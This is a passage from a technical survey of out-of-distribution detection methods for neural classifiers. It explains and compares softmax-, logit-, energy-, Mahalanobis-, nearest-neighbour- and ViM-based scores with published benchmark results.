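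Assuming convexity is not enough. The natural rule accepts the convex hull of the training samples, the smallest convex region that contains them. But suppose nearly all of the in-distribution's probability is spread along the edge of a disc and the rest lies inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so it misses nearly all of the probability. Requiring the in-distribution to have a density rules this case out, because the edge then carries no probability. But the probability can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the edge, so no fixed number of samples suffices for all such distributions.

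Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that their results may explain why detectors work in practice despite the impossibility theorems, since real datasets may satisfy assumptions like these. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, similarly note that the conditions of their own impossibility theorems may not hold in some practical settings. The guarantees are still hard to apply to image classifiers, because the learner has to know τ or the smoothness constants in advance, and those describe the relation between the training data and outliers that nobody has seen. The number of balls of radius τ needed to fill a region also grows exponentially with its dimension. If a region is ten times as wide as a ball in every direction, covering it takes at least ten balls in one dimension and a hundred or more in two, and a small colour image has 3,072 dimensions.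 Such a method could work only if images occupy a much lower-dimensional part of pixel space, or if the detector measures distance in a more compact representation of the image.

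## Scoring inputs by the classifier's outputs

A trained classifier provides a more compact representation of its inputs. A CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 pixel values to ten logits, and the simplest detectors compute a score from those logits. The scores below are all post-hoc.

### The scores and their first results

The maximum softmax probability, max_k p̂(k|x), takes one pass through the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on text as well as images. Using a network trained on film reviews, the score separated film reviews from customer reviews of products with an AUROC of 95%. It did worse when the new inputs resembled the training data. The AUROC was 75% for newsgroup posts about five subjects left out of training, and 61% for weblog words when a part-of-speech tagger was trained on the Wall Street Journal. The tagger's average top probability on the weblog words was 93%. Salehi and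 colleagues credit this work with showing that a detector does not need a model of p(x), and in 2021 they still considered the score hard to beat.

Entropy uses all K probabilities:

H(x) = −Σ_k p̂(k|x) log p̂(k|x)

The entropy H(x) of the softmax output is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have equal probability, so the detection score is −H(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which equals log K − H(x) and is therefore equivalent to −H(x) as a detection score. Its results were close to those of the maximum softmax probability.

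ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes both the softmax and the image:

1. Divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, and call the largest resulting probability S_T(x).
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this probability: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_T(x)).
3. Pass x̃ through the network and use S_T(x̃) as the score.

For small ε, the second step raises log S_T by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tend to have larger gradients than outliers with the same score, so the step separates the two groups' scores. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

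With CIFAR-10 as the training data and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) and from 38.9% to 23.4% for a Wide ResNet. It barely helped with near outliers. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers, FPR95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1%.

Tuning also improves these figures. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and tested on the rest, although they report that the choice of outliers for tuning doesn't seem to matter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this procedure produces a separate ε for every outlier dataset, and instead searches for ε using only in-distribution data.

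In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) scored inputs by the largest logit, f_max(x) = max_k f_k(x), instead of the largest softmax probability, because large datasets contain many similar classes. A network may easily recognize a dog but be unable to tell its breed. The softmax then spreads probability over several breeds, so the top probability is low even though the image is familiar, while the top logit can stay high.

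With a ResNet-50, the maximum logit raised the mean AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (90.08% against 90.22%), whose ten classes are easier to tell apart. For ImageNet against noise that sets each pixel at random to one of two extreme values, it lowered AUROC from 89% to 79%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits in the log-sum-exp function:

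LSE(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Energy, a term borrowed from physics, is −LSE(x), so the energy score is LSE(x). For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the mean FPR95 over six outlier sets was 33.0% with the energy score, compared with 51.0% with the maximum softmax probability and 35.7% with ODIN, which, unlike the energy score, needs tuning. Compared with the maximum softmax probability, the energy score raised mean AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and lowered AUROC on two of the six sets, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on SVHN. Separately from this post-hoc score, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with example outliers to widen the energy gap between in-distribution inputs and outliers.

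### How the scores are related

Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives an identity that connects three of the scores:

log p̂_max(x) = f_max(x) − LSE(x)

The maximum logit is therefore the energy score plus the log of the top probability. Since the top probability lies between 1/K and 1, the identity also gives

f_max(x) ≤ LSE(x) ≤ f_max(x) + log K

If the top class has 99% of the probability, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by only 0.01. The two scores can differ more when there are many classes. If all the other logits are 7 below the top one, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by 0.008 with ten classes and by 0.65 with a thousand.

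Three inputs to a three-class network, A, B and C, show how the scores differ. The logits for A and B are offset by a constant 5 in every class, and the network's prediction for C is split between two classes.

| Score | A: (10, 2, 1) | B: (5, −3, −4) | C: (10, 10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.5000 |
| Negative entropy | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.694 |
| Maximum minus mean logit | 5.67 | 5.67 | 3.00 |
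| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Energy score | 10.0005 | 5.0005 | 10.693 |

The first three scores are the same for A and B, because adding a constant to every logit does not change them. The energy scores of A and B differ by 5. The energy score also ranks C above A, because when two inputs have the same maximum logit, it gives a higher rank to the one whose class is less certain.

The third row shows what temperature scaling does. Write f̄ for the mean of the K logits and v for their variance. At high temperature,

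log S_T(x) ≈ −log K + (f_max − f̄)/T − v/(2T²)

As T grows, the last term becomes negligible relative to the one before it, so the softmax score ranks inputs by their maximum logit minus their mean logit. Liang and colleagues found that the lower logits of in-distribution images are more spread out than those of outliers with a similar gap, so the variance term makes in-distribution images harder to separate from outliers. In their experiments, raising T above about 100 made little difference.

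At ordinary temperature, softmax depends heavily on the second-highest logit. The odds against the top class are

(1 − p̂_max) / p̂_max = Σ exp(f_k − f_max), summed over the other classes

A class whose logit is 3 below the largest adds 0.05 to this sum, and one 10 below adds 0.00005. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a dog for which "cat" is a close second and the vehicle classes have much lower logits. They also show a Tiny ImageNet image with one large logit and nine lower ones close together. The lead of "dog" over "cat" understates how strongly the network responds to the dog image. A high temperature gives more weight to the lead of "dog" over the other eight classes.

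Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute ODIN's success to its temperature scaling, which they say returns the softmax score to logit space. But it can recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax score unchanged at every temperature.

The energy score can also include a temperature T, which makes it T log Σ_k exp(f_k/T). At high temperature it approaches T log K + f̄, so it ranks inputs by their mean logit and loses the information in the largest one. This explains why Liu and colleagues found that energy became a worse detector as T rose from 1 towards 1,000.

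With two classes, several of these scores rank inputs identically. If the logits differ by d, the maximum softmax probability is 1/(1 + e^(−|d|)), which rises with |d|, as do the negative entropy and the gap between the maximum and mean logits. With three classes, the rankings can differ. The maximum softmax probability ranks (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) above (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), but negative entropy reverses the order. The second output has lower entropy, 0.78 compared with 0.95, because it gives one class almost no probability. The maximum logit and the energy score can rank inputs differently from the other scores even with two classes, since they change when both logits increase by the same amount.

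### What the scores estimate

Softmax outputs estimate p(y|x,i), so the maximum softmax probability estimates the probability of the most likely class, and the entropy estimates how uncertain the class is. The maximum logit minus the mean logit is also a function of these probabilities, because two logits differ by the same amount as their log-probabilities. None of these scores estimates p(i|x), and all of them can make an ambiguous in-distribution image look out-of-distribution.

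The energy score appears to offer something more. Liu and colleagues describe it as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", and Wu and colleagues write out the assumption behind this reading. The logits have to define a joint density of inputs and classes,

p(x, y|i) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is the same for every input. Summing over the classes gives log p(x|i) = LSE(x) − log Z, which would make the energy score equivalent to input density. The maximum logit would then be log p(x|i) plus the log of the top class probability, up to a constant, and so would combine density with class probability.

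Ordinary training does not make this assumption true. The cross-entropy loss for an input x of class y is

−f_y(x) + LSE(x)

The cross-entropy loss at an input x is LSE(x), the log-sum-exp of the logits, minus the logit of the correct class. Adding the same amount c(x) to every logit changes both terms by c(x), so the loss and the class probabilities stay the same, but the energy score, which is LSE(x), changes by c(x). For any function h(x), choosing c(x) = h(x) − LSE(x) gives a classifier with the same loss and predictions whose energy score is exactly h(x). That function could be the log density, its negative or something unrelated to the data, so a low training loss is not evidence that the energy score follows density.

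Liu and colleagues argue from the loss gradient that training lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs, which means raising their energy score. A small gradient step of size η on the logits changes the energy score by about

η (p̂(y|x) − Σ_k p̂(k|x)²)

If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score rises by 0.16η when the first class is correct and falls by 0.34η when the second is. So the argument holds for training inputs that the network already classifies correctly. But the step only spreads the logits further apart around the same mean. This makes the network more certain of the class but doesn't measure how common such inputs are.

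In practice, the optimizer and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training) largely determine the free constant. The last layer computes f_k = w_k · z + b_k, where z is the feature vector. The loss gradients for the K weight vectors sum to zero, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent leaves the sum of the weight vectors where it started, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. The mean logit is then nearly the same for every input. (Optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately, do not guarantee this.) If the mean is exactly zero,

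LSE(x) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p̂(k|x)

In such a network, the energy score depends only on the estimated class probabilities. It equals log K plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the reverse divergence. Inputs A and B could not both occur in this network, because their mean logits differ by 5.

The level of the logits is meaningful when the training loss fixes it. A multi-label classifier, which can assign several classes to one image, usually passes each logit through its own sigmoid function. The ideal logit is the log-odds that the class is present, so adding a constant to it would change the loss. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained such classifiers on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two sets of photographs that often contain several objects. The maximum logit achieved AUROCs of 90.9% and 90.3%. Applying a softmax to the COCO classifier's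 logits, which discards their level, caused a 19.6% drop.

JEM, a "joint energy-based model", is a classifier trained so that its energy score does fit the log density. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Liu and colleagues report that JEM's likelihood gets an AUROC of 0.67 on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, while its maximum softmax probability gets 0.89 on SVHN and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The energy score of an ordinary classifier gets 0.91 and 0.87. Density was also a poor detection score for the generative models in the previous section, so the energy score's success must come from something other than estimating density.

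### Why the size of the logits still helps

If CIFAR-10's classes do not overlap, the ideal top probability is 1 for every in-distribution image, and a softmax would need infinitely large gaps between logits to reach it. Training stops before then, and it may widen the gaps more for some inputs than for others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. On this view, the size of an input's logits reflects how far training has gone for similar inputs, which is a property of the unfinished network that the ideal solution would not have.

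A logit has three factors, apart from its bias:

f_k(x) = ‖w_k‖ ‖z(x)‖ cos θ_k + b_k

where θ_k is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class k. Only the feature norm ‖z(x)‖ is common to all classes and varies with the input. It multiplies the logits, so it changes the gaps between them as well as their level. For a training image that the network classifies correctly, a larger norm lowers the loss.

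This incentive cannot fully explain why in-distribution images have larger feature norms than outliers. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with weight decay strong enough to shrink the norms overall, and in-distribution images still had larger norms. They explain this by showing that a feature norm is the maximum logit of a classifier hidden in the network. At any layer of a simple network, the final logits are a matrix times that layer's features, although the matrix depends on the input. Replacing each entry of the matrix with its sign, +1 or −1, gives the hidden classifier. If the features are (3, 0, 2) and the signs for the correct class are (+1, −1, +1), its logit is 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, which is also the features' L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Park and colleagues prove that the logit equals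 the norm whenever a class's signs match the pattern of active and inactive features, and they bound the difference when the match is imperfect.

The theorem assumes, without explaining why, that outliers get small logits from the hidden classifier. Park and colleagues' experiments, which trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images under several labelling schemes, are more informative. The feature norm separated the training images from outliers even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. It also separated new CIFAR-10 images from outliers, but only when images with the same label were related in content. The feature norm therefore seems to measure how strongly an input triggers distinctions that the network has learned, whether or not those distinctions are meaningful.

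The familiarity hypothesis similarly holds that the detector responds to the absence of familiar features. Many learned features respond to a particular pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and the logit of a class is a weighted sum of these features. An unfamiliar object has fewer of the patterns that the known classes rely on, so it activates fewer features strongly and every logit tends to be low. The detector can therefore flag the object without representing its new patterns.

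Counts of active features support this. In a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes, about ten features exceed an activation of 1 for an average image of those classes, compared with about six for an average image of the other four. A more detailed test uses a classifier for eight kinds of object and photographs of seven other kinds. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the features lower the logit by a total of about 7.5 compared with an average image of the predicted class. Weak responses from features that normally detect the object and support the class account for 6.2 of this reduction. Features that detect something in the object and count against the class account for only 0.13. The choice of photograph partly explains this result, because a photograph with a low logit is likely to lack strong supporting features.

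Outliers activate fewer features than in-distribution images only if we count strong activations. Park and colleagues found that outliers have more nonzero features, so a known object seems to activate a small set of features strongly, while an unknown one activates more of them weakly. Inactive features can also be characteristic of a class, but an ordinary norm leaves them out, so Park and colleagues propose a "negative-aware" norm that includes them.

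*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) likewise treats the maximum logit as a measure of the in-distribution attributes in an image, but it assumes that outliers contain fewer of these attributes. The assumption can fail in either direction. A dog half hidden behind a fence shows fewer familiar features and may look like an outlier, while a photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal still contains all of the dog's features. An unknown input can also have features with large magnitudes for reasons unrelated to the known classes. *GHOST*, an open-set method that fits a Gaussian to each class's features, standardizes the logits to reduce the effect of feature magnitude.

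### When the ranking of the scores changes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores on six ImageNet classifiers (three convolutional networks and three transformers). Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent, averaged over six outlier sets.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
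|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.7 / 77.8 | 74.8 / 80.3 | 73.9 / 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6 / 75.0 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.6 / 64.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.9 / 56.8 | 79.1 / 55.9 | 76.0 / 63.7 |
| Vision Transformer | 85.9 / 45.2 | 83.2 / 39.9 | 81.4 / 40.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 83.7 / 54.2 | 83.6 / 47.9 | 82.2 / 48.7 |
| Eva | 88.0 / 40.9 | 87.6 / 36.6 | 86.9 / 34.8 |

The energy score's AUROC is 6 points higher than that of the maximum softmax probability on MobileNetV3 and 6 points lower on EfficientNetV2. These pretrained networks may differ in training as well as architecture, so the comparison does not show which causes the reversal.

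The best score also depends on the measure. The maximum softmax probability has the best AUROC on five of the six networks, but the best FPR95 only on ResNet-50d. On the Vision Transformer, it has the highest AUROC but accepts 45% of outliers, compared with 40% for the maximum logit. This is probably because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images. With a thousand classes, many of those images may show familiar objects whose exact class is uncertain, and softmax gives them especially low scores.

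Shijo and colleagues trace the differences between networks to the logits below the top one. When these logits rise, the energy score rises and the maximum softmax probability falls, while the maximum logit does not depend on them. Adding a lower logit to the score should help if it is higher for in-distribution images, and subtracting it should help if it is higher for outliers, which varies with the network and the logit's rank. Their method, ATLI, therefore selects a tenth of the ranked logits for each network and chooses whether to add or subtract each one. It makes these choices using artificial outliers, half of which are blends of two training images and half unlikely feature vectors drawn from a Gaussian. ATLI improves on the maximum logit for all six networks and lowers the mean FPR95 from 54.5% to 47.8%.

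The ranking changes again for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that softmax generally separates outliers better than the maximum logit does on CLIP, the opposite of the earlier ResNet-50 results on ImageNet. They also find that outliers have higher logits for the classes CLIP does not choose, so subtracting those logits should help. Their score, LogitGap, is the top logit minus the mean of the others. Softmax ranks inputs by this same quantity at high temperature. A refined version of LogitGap averages only the highest-ranked of the other logits.

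They offer a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more outliers than softmax when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With a thousand classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, and the two scores then rank inputs almost identically unless the logits are very large. Such a guarantee also cannot hold for every pair of distributions if both detectors must accept the same share of in-distribution inputs, because distributions concentrated on two inputs that the scores rank differently can favour either score.

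## Scoring inputs by the classifier's internal features

Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits does not change the cross-entropy loss, so an ordinary classifier's energy score does not have to follow the density of its inputs. One way to set this constant for each input is to fit a density model to the classifier's features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 such features.

### Mahalanobis distance

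Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class with a Gaussian distribution:

1. Compute the mean μ_k of the feature vectors z of each class k in the training set.
2. Subtract each training image's class mean from its features, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
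3. For a test input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, D_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).
4. Use −min_k D_k(z) as the score.

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which training features vary little. If one feature has variance 4 and another, uncorrelated with it, has variance 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first and 16 in the second.

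Under the Gaussian model, log p(z|k) = C − ½D_k(z), where C is the same for every class and input. The score is therefore equivalent to the highest class log density. Expanding the square shows how this relates to the logits:

−½D_k(z) = w_k · z + b_k − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, with w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The first two terms have the form of a logit. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. If the classes are equally common, the model's class probabilities are therefore those of a softmax classifier. The Gaussian fit determines the last term, which cross-entropy training does not constrain.

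Lee and colleagues take the match with softmax as a reason to expect Gaussian features, but softmax class probabilities don't imply Gaussian features. Multiplying every joint density p(z,k) by the same function of z leaves the class probabilities unchanged and can make the features arbitrarily far from Gaussian. They also report that assigning images to the class with the smallest D_k is about as accurate as the softmax. That supports the model's boundaries between classes, which don't depend on the shared factor. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested each class's features for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject because of small departures from normality, so the result doesn't show how poor the approximation is.

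The highest class density combines two familiar quantities. For any model of features and classes,

max_k log p(z,k|i) = log p(z|i) + log max_k p(k|z,i)

and with equally common Gaussian classes the left-hand side is −½ min_k D_k(z) plus a constant. Under these assumptions, the Mahalanobis score is the log density of the features plus the log of the top class probability, just as the maximum logit is under the energy score's assumption. The density dominates. With ten classes, the second term never falls below −2.3, while with 512 Gaussian features the standard deviation of ½D_k within a class is 16. And since this is a density, using it alone amounts to assuming outliers spread evenly over feature space.

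The published results depend heavily on two additions to the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues move each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, as ODIN does, and they take a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, fitting the weights by logistic regression on validation samples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as outliers, FPR95 was 67.5% with the maximum softmax probability, 13.5% with ODIN and 45.5% with the Mahalanobis distance on the final features. Changing the pixels alone lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 7.7%, combining layers alone lowered it to 8.6%, and doing both lowered it to 3.6%.

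Combining layers doesn't help on every network. On BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 86.6% over four outlier sets with the final features, but only 56% when they included lower layers. This probably explains some of the very poor Mahalanobis results on ImageNet in other papers. Newer work still combines layers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) models several together, and cites medical and industrial benchmarks on which the performance of post-hoc methods varies widely outside the settings they were developed for.

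### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Jie Ren, who had proposed likelihood ratios for generative models in 2019, later applied the same idea to features. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If D₀(z) is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the score is

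s(x) = −min_k [D_k(z) − D₀(z)]

The score is equivalent to the highest class log density minus the background log density, because log p(z|k) − log p₀(z) = −½[D_k(z) − D₀(z)] plus a constant. By the identity above, this difference is a log density ratio plus the log of the top class probability. The assumed outliers have the same overall mean and covariance as the training features but don't cluster by class.

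Ren and colleagues explain the benefit of the relative distance with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two in-distribution classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension, outliers have means of −3 and +3, and every other dimension has mean zero for all groups. The standard deviation is 0.25 throughout. In the first dimension, the expected squared distance to the nearest class is about 1 for in-distribution inputs and (2/0.25)² + 1 = 65 for outliers. But the other 1,023 dimensions add noise with a standard deviation of about 45 to the squared distance in both groups, so the gap of 64 is only about 1.4 standard deviations. The plain distance has an AUROC of 83.1%, while the relative distance has an AUROC of 100% because the uninformative terms nearly cancel.

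They found a similar pattern in real features. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 inputs had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 inputs in the 120 directions in which training features vary most. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, and the sum over those directions masked the difference. The AUROCs below, in percent, come from their experiments, with the in-distribution dataset listed first in each pair.

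| Network and task | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Convolutional network, DNA of known against new bacteria | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT before fine-tuning, known against new user requests | 75.5 | 92.0 | none |
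| BERT after fine-tuning, same task | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| Fine-tuned Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Fine-tuned Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

The relative distance helps most when the features contain a lot of information irrelevant to the classes, as in a language model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the plain distance is sometimes slightly better. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes the uninformative directions and so leaves little for the background Gaussian to correct. On the DNA task, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

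The cancellation can make the relative distance miss some obvious outliers. Suppose an outlier in the simulation lies 100 standard deviations from zero in one of the 1,023 other dimensions. Both D_k and D₀ rise by about 10,000, so the relative score barely changes, although the plain distance would easily flag the input. The relative distance suits near outliers, which Ren and colleagues designed it to detect.

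### When a worse Gaussian fit detects better

Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, first estimating the means and covariance from the training data, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. This lowered the likelihood of in-distribution features but improved detection at every step. With the identity matrix, the score is the negative squared Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

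Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on a smaller problem. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet images used as outliers, the Mahalanobis distance beat the Euclidean one. The two results are compatible because the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance of the training features to set how much each direction counts towards the score, while the best weights depend on where outliers differ from the training data. The in-distribution likelihood doesn't account for that difference.

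This also limits what better covariance estimates can achieve in general, though they may still help on particular outliers. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance, which raises the Mahalanobis distance's mean AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8% over four near-outlier comparisons with a ResNet-18 and also improves the relative distance. With the adjusted covariance, the plain distance still estimates a log density and the relative distance still estimates a log density ratio. For ImageNet against the semantically shifted images of ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that the relative distance did better than the plain one with ResNets, but about the same or worse with Vision Transformers.

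### Nearest neighbours and normalized features

Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and measure the distance to actual training features:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its length, and store the results.
2. Do the same to the features of the test input.
3. Find the Euclidean distance r_k from the test vector to its k-th nearest stored vector, and use −r_k as the score.

They use k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. (Here k counts neighbours rather than classes.)

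The link to density is a textbook estimate. A ball of radius r_k around the test vector holds k of the n stored vectors. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives

p̂(z|i) = k / (n c r_k^d)

where d is the dimension of the space and c a constant. For fixed k and n, this falls strictly as r_k grows, so −r_k is equivalent to the estimated density. Unit vectors with m coordinates lie on a sphere of dimension m − 1, so 512 features give d = 511. A 1% increase in r_k then cuts the estimated density by a factor of about 160. The numerical values are hardly credible as densities, but the ranking is the same whatever d is, as long as it is the same everywhere.

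Sun and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting the score to p(i|z). If a share ε of test inputs are outliers, they assume that the outliers have constant density c₀ wherever the estimated in-distribution density is below

t = βεc₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)]

and density zero elsewhere. Accepting inputs with r_k below a matching radius is then the same as accepting inputs whose estimated p(i|z) is at least β. To see why, take an input with estimated density at or above t. No outliers can occur there, so p̂(i|z) = 1. Below t, Bayes' rule gives a probability below β. The proof holds for any sample size because both sides use the same density estimate. But the assumption builds the answer in, since it places outliers exactly where the detector rejects. This is the earlier equivalence between density and a flat out-distribution, moved from pixels to normalized features.

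With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had a mean FPR95 of 29.2% over five outlier sets, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for the energy score. The Mahalanobis distance did better than the nearest-neighbour score on SVHN's house numbers, accepting 9.2% of them against 28.0%, but worse on the Places365 scenes, accepting 83.5% against 47.8%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had a slightly lower mean FPR95 than the energy score (54.7% against 58.4%) but a lower AUROC (84.4% against 86.2%). It was far better on textures and worse on scenes. Searching only 1% of the training images gave almost the same results.

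Normalizing feature vectors to unit length matters more than the choice between nearest-neighbour distances and fitted Gaussians. In a separate ImageNet experiment, using a network trained to pull features of the same class together, normalization lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explain the improvement by the larger feature norms of in-distribution images. For example, if a stored vector has length 10, an in-distribution test vector of length 15 at an angle of 30° to it is 8.1 away, while an outlier of length 5 at 45° is only 7.4 away. After normalization, the distances are 0.52 and 0.77, so the outlier is farther away, as it should be.

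*Mahalanobis++* (Mueller and Hein, 2025) applies normalization to the Gaussian method. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it, the method scales every feature vector to unit length, estimates the class means and shared covariance from the scaled vectors, and computes the usual distance, with nothing to tune. An invertible linear change of coordinates would leave Mahalanobis distances unchanged, but dividing each vector by its own length is nonlinear, so it can change the ranking of inputs.

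The normalized score still estimates the highest class log density, but only for the direction of the features. The Gaussian is an approximation here, since unit vectors lie on a sphere. If the covariance were a multiple of the identity and all class means had the same length, the score would rank inputs by the cosine of the angle to the nearest class mean. Normalization discards the information in the feature norm, but it can still improve detection if differences in norm distort the distances.

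Scores that start from a different idea can also end up close to these. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) starts from the Vendi Score, which measures how diverse a collection is, and names Mahalanobis-type feature densities as the closest existing methods.

### ViM and the part of the features that logits leave out

A ResNet-50 for ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 independent directions in feature space therefore have no effect on any logit, and an input can be very unusual in those directions without changing any output score. Wang and colleagues designed ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", to use both kinds of information:

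1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no bias terms.
2. Find the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest on average, in terms of their squares. Wang and colleagues use D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 otherwise.
3. For a test input, compute the residual r(x), the length of the part of its features outside these D directions.
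4. Multiply r(x) by a constant α to get the logit of a virtual extra class. The constant is the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual.
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. The virtual class's probability, q(x), is high for suspected outliers.

Written out,

q(x) = e^(αr(x)) / (Σ_k e^(f_k(x)) + e^(αr(x)))

and the log-odds against the virtual class are

log[(1 − q(x)) / q(x)] = LSE(x) − αr(x)

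Log-odds increase strictly with 1 − q(x), so ViM ranks inputs exactly as the energy score minus the scaled residual does. This weighted sum of two scores can also be computed directly, without the virtual class or the softmax.

The method uses no outliers, and α makes the virtual logit equal to the top logit on average over the training images, so q(x) shouldn't be read as the probability that x is an outlier. An ordinary training image whose virtual and top logits are equal, with all others negligible, gets q = 0.5. LSE(x) − αr(x) would be the log density of the features, up to a constant, under two assumptions: that the energy score is the log density within the main directions, and that density outside them falls off as e^(−αr). Cross-entropy training doesn't enforce the first assumption. The second differs from a Gaussian, whose log density falls with r².

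Wang and colleagues compared the scores on two ImageNet classifiers. The table shows AUROC in percent. ReAct clips the features before computing the energy score.

| Score | BiT, textures | BiT, iNaturalist | BiT, mean of four sets | Vision Transformer, mean of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Energy score | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 94.9 |
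| ReAct with energy score | 90.6 | 91.5 | 84.5 | 95.1 |
| Residual alone | 97.7 | 76.8 | 84.1 | 92.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 96.0 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 96.2 |

On BiT, the residual detects textures very well but does much worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. The iNaturalist images have the smallest average residual of the four outlier sets, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures. ViM outperforms both of its components on every outlier set but ranks only third on iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis distance also depends heavily on the low-variance directions that make up the residual, because it divides by their variance. But Ren and colleagues found that the high-variance directions were the useful ones for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so no fixed choice of directions suits all outliers.

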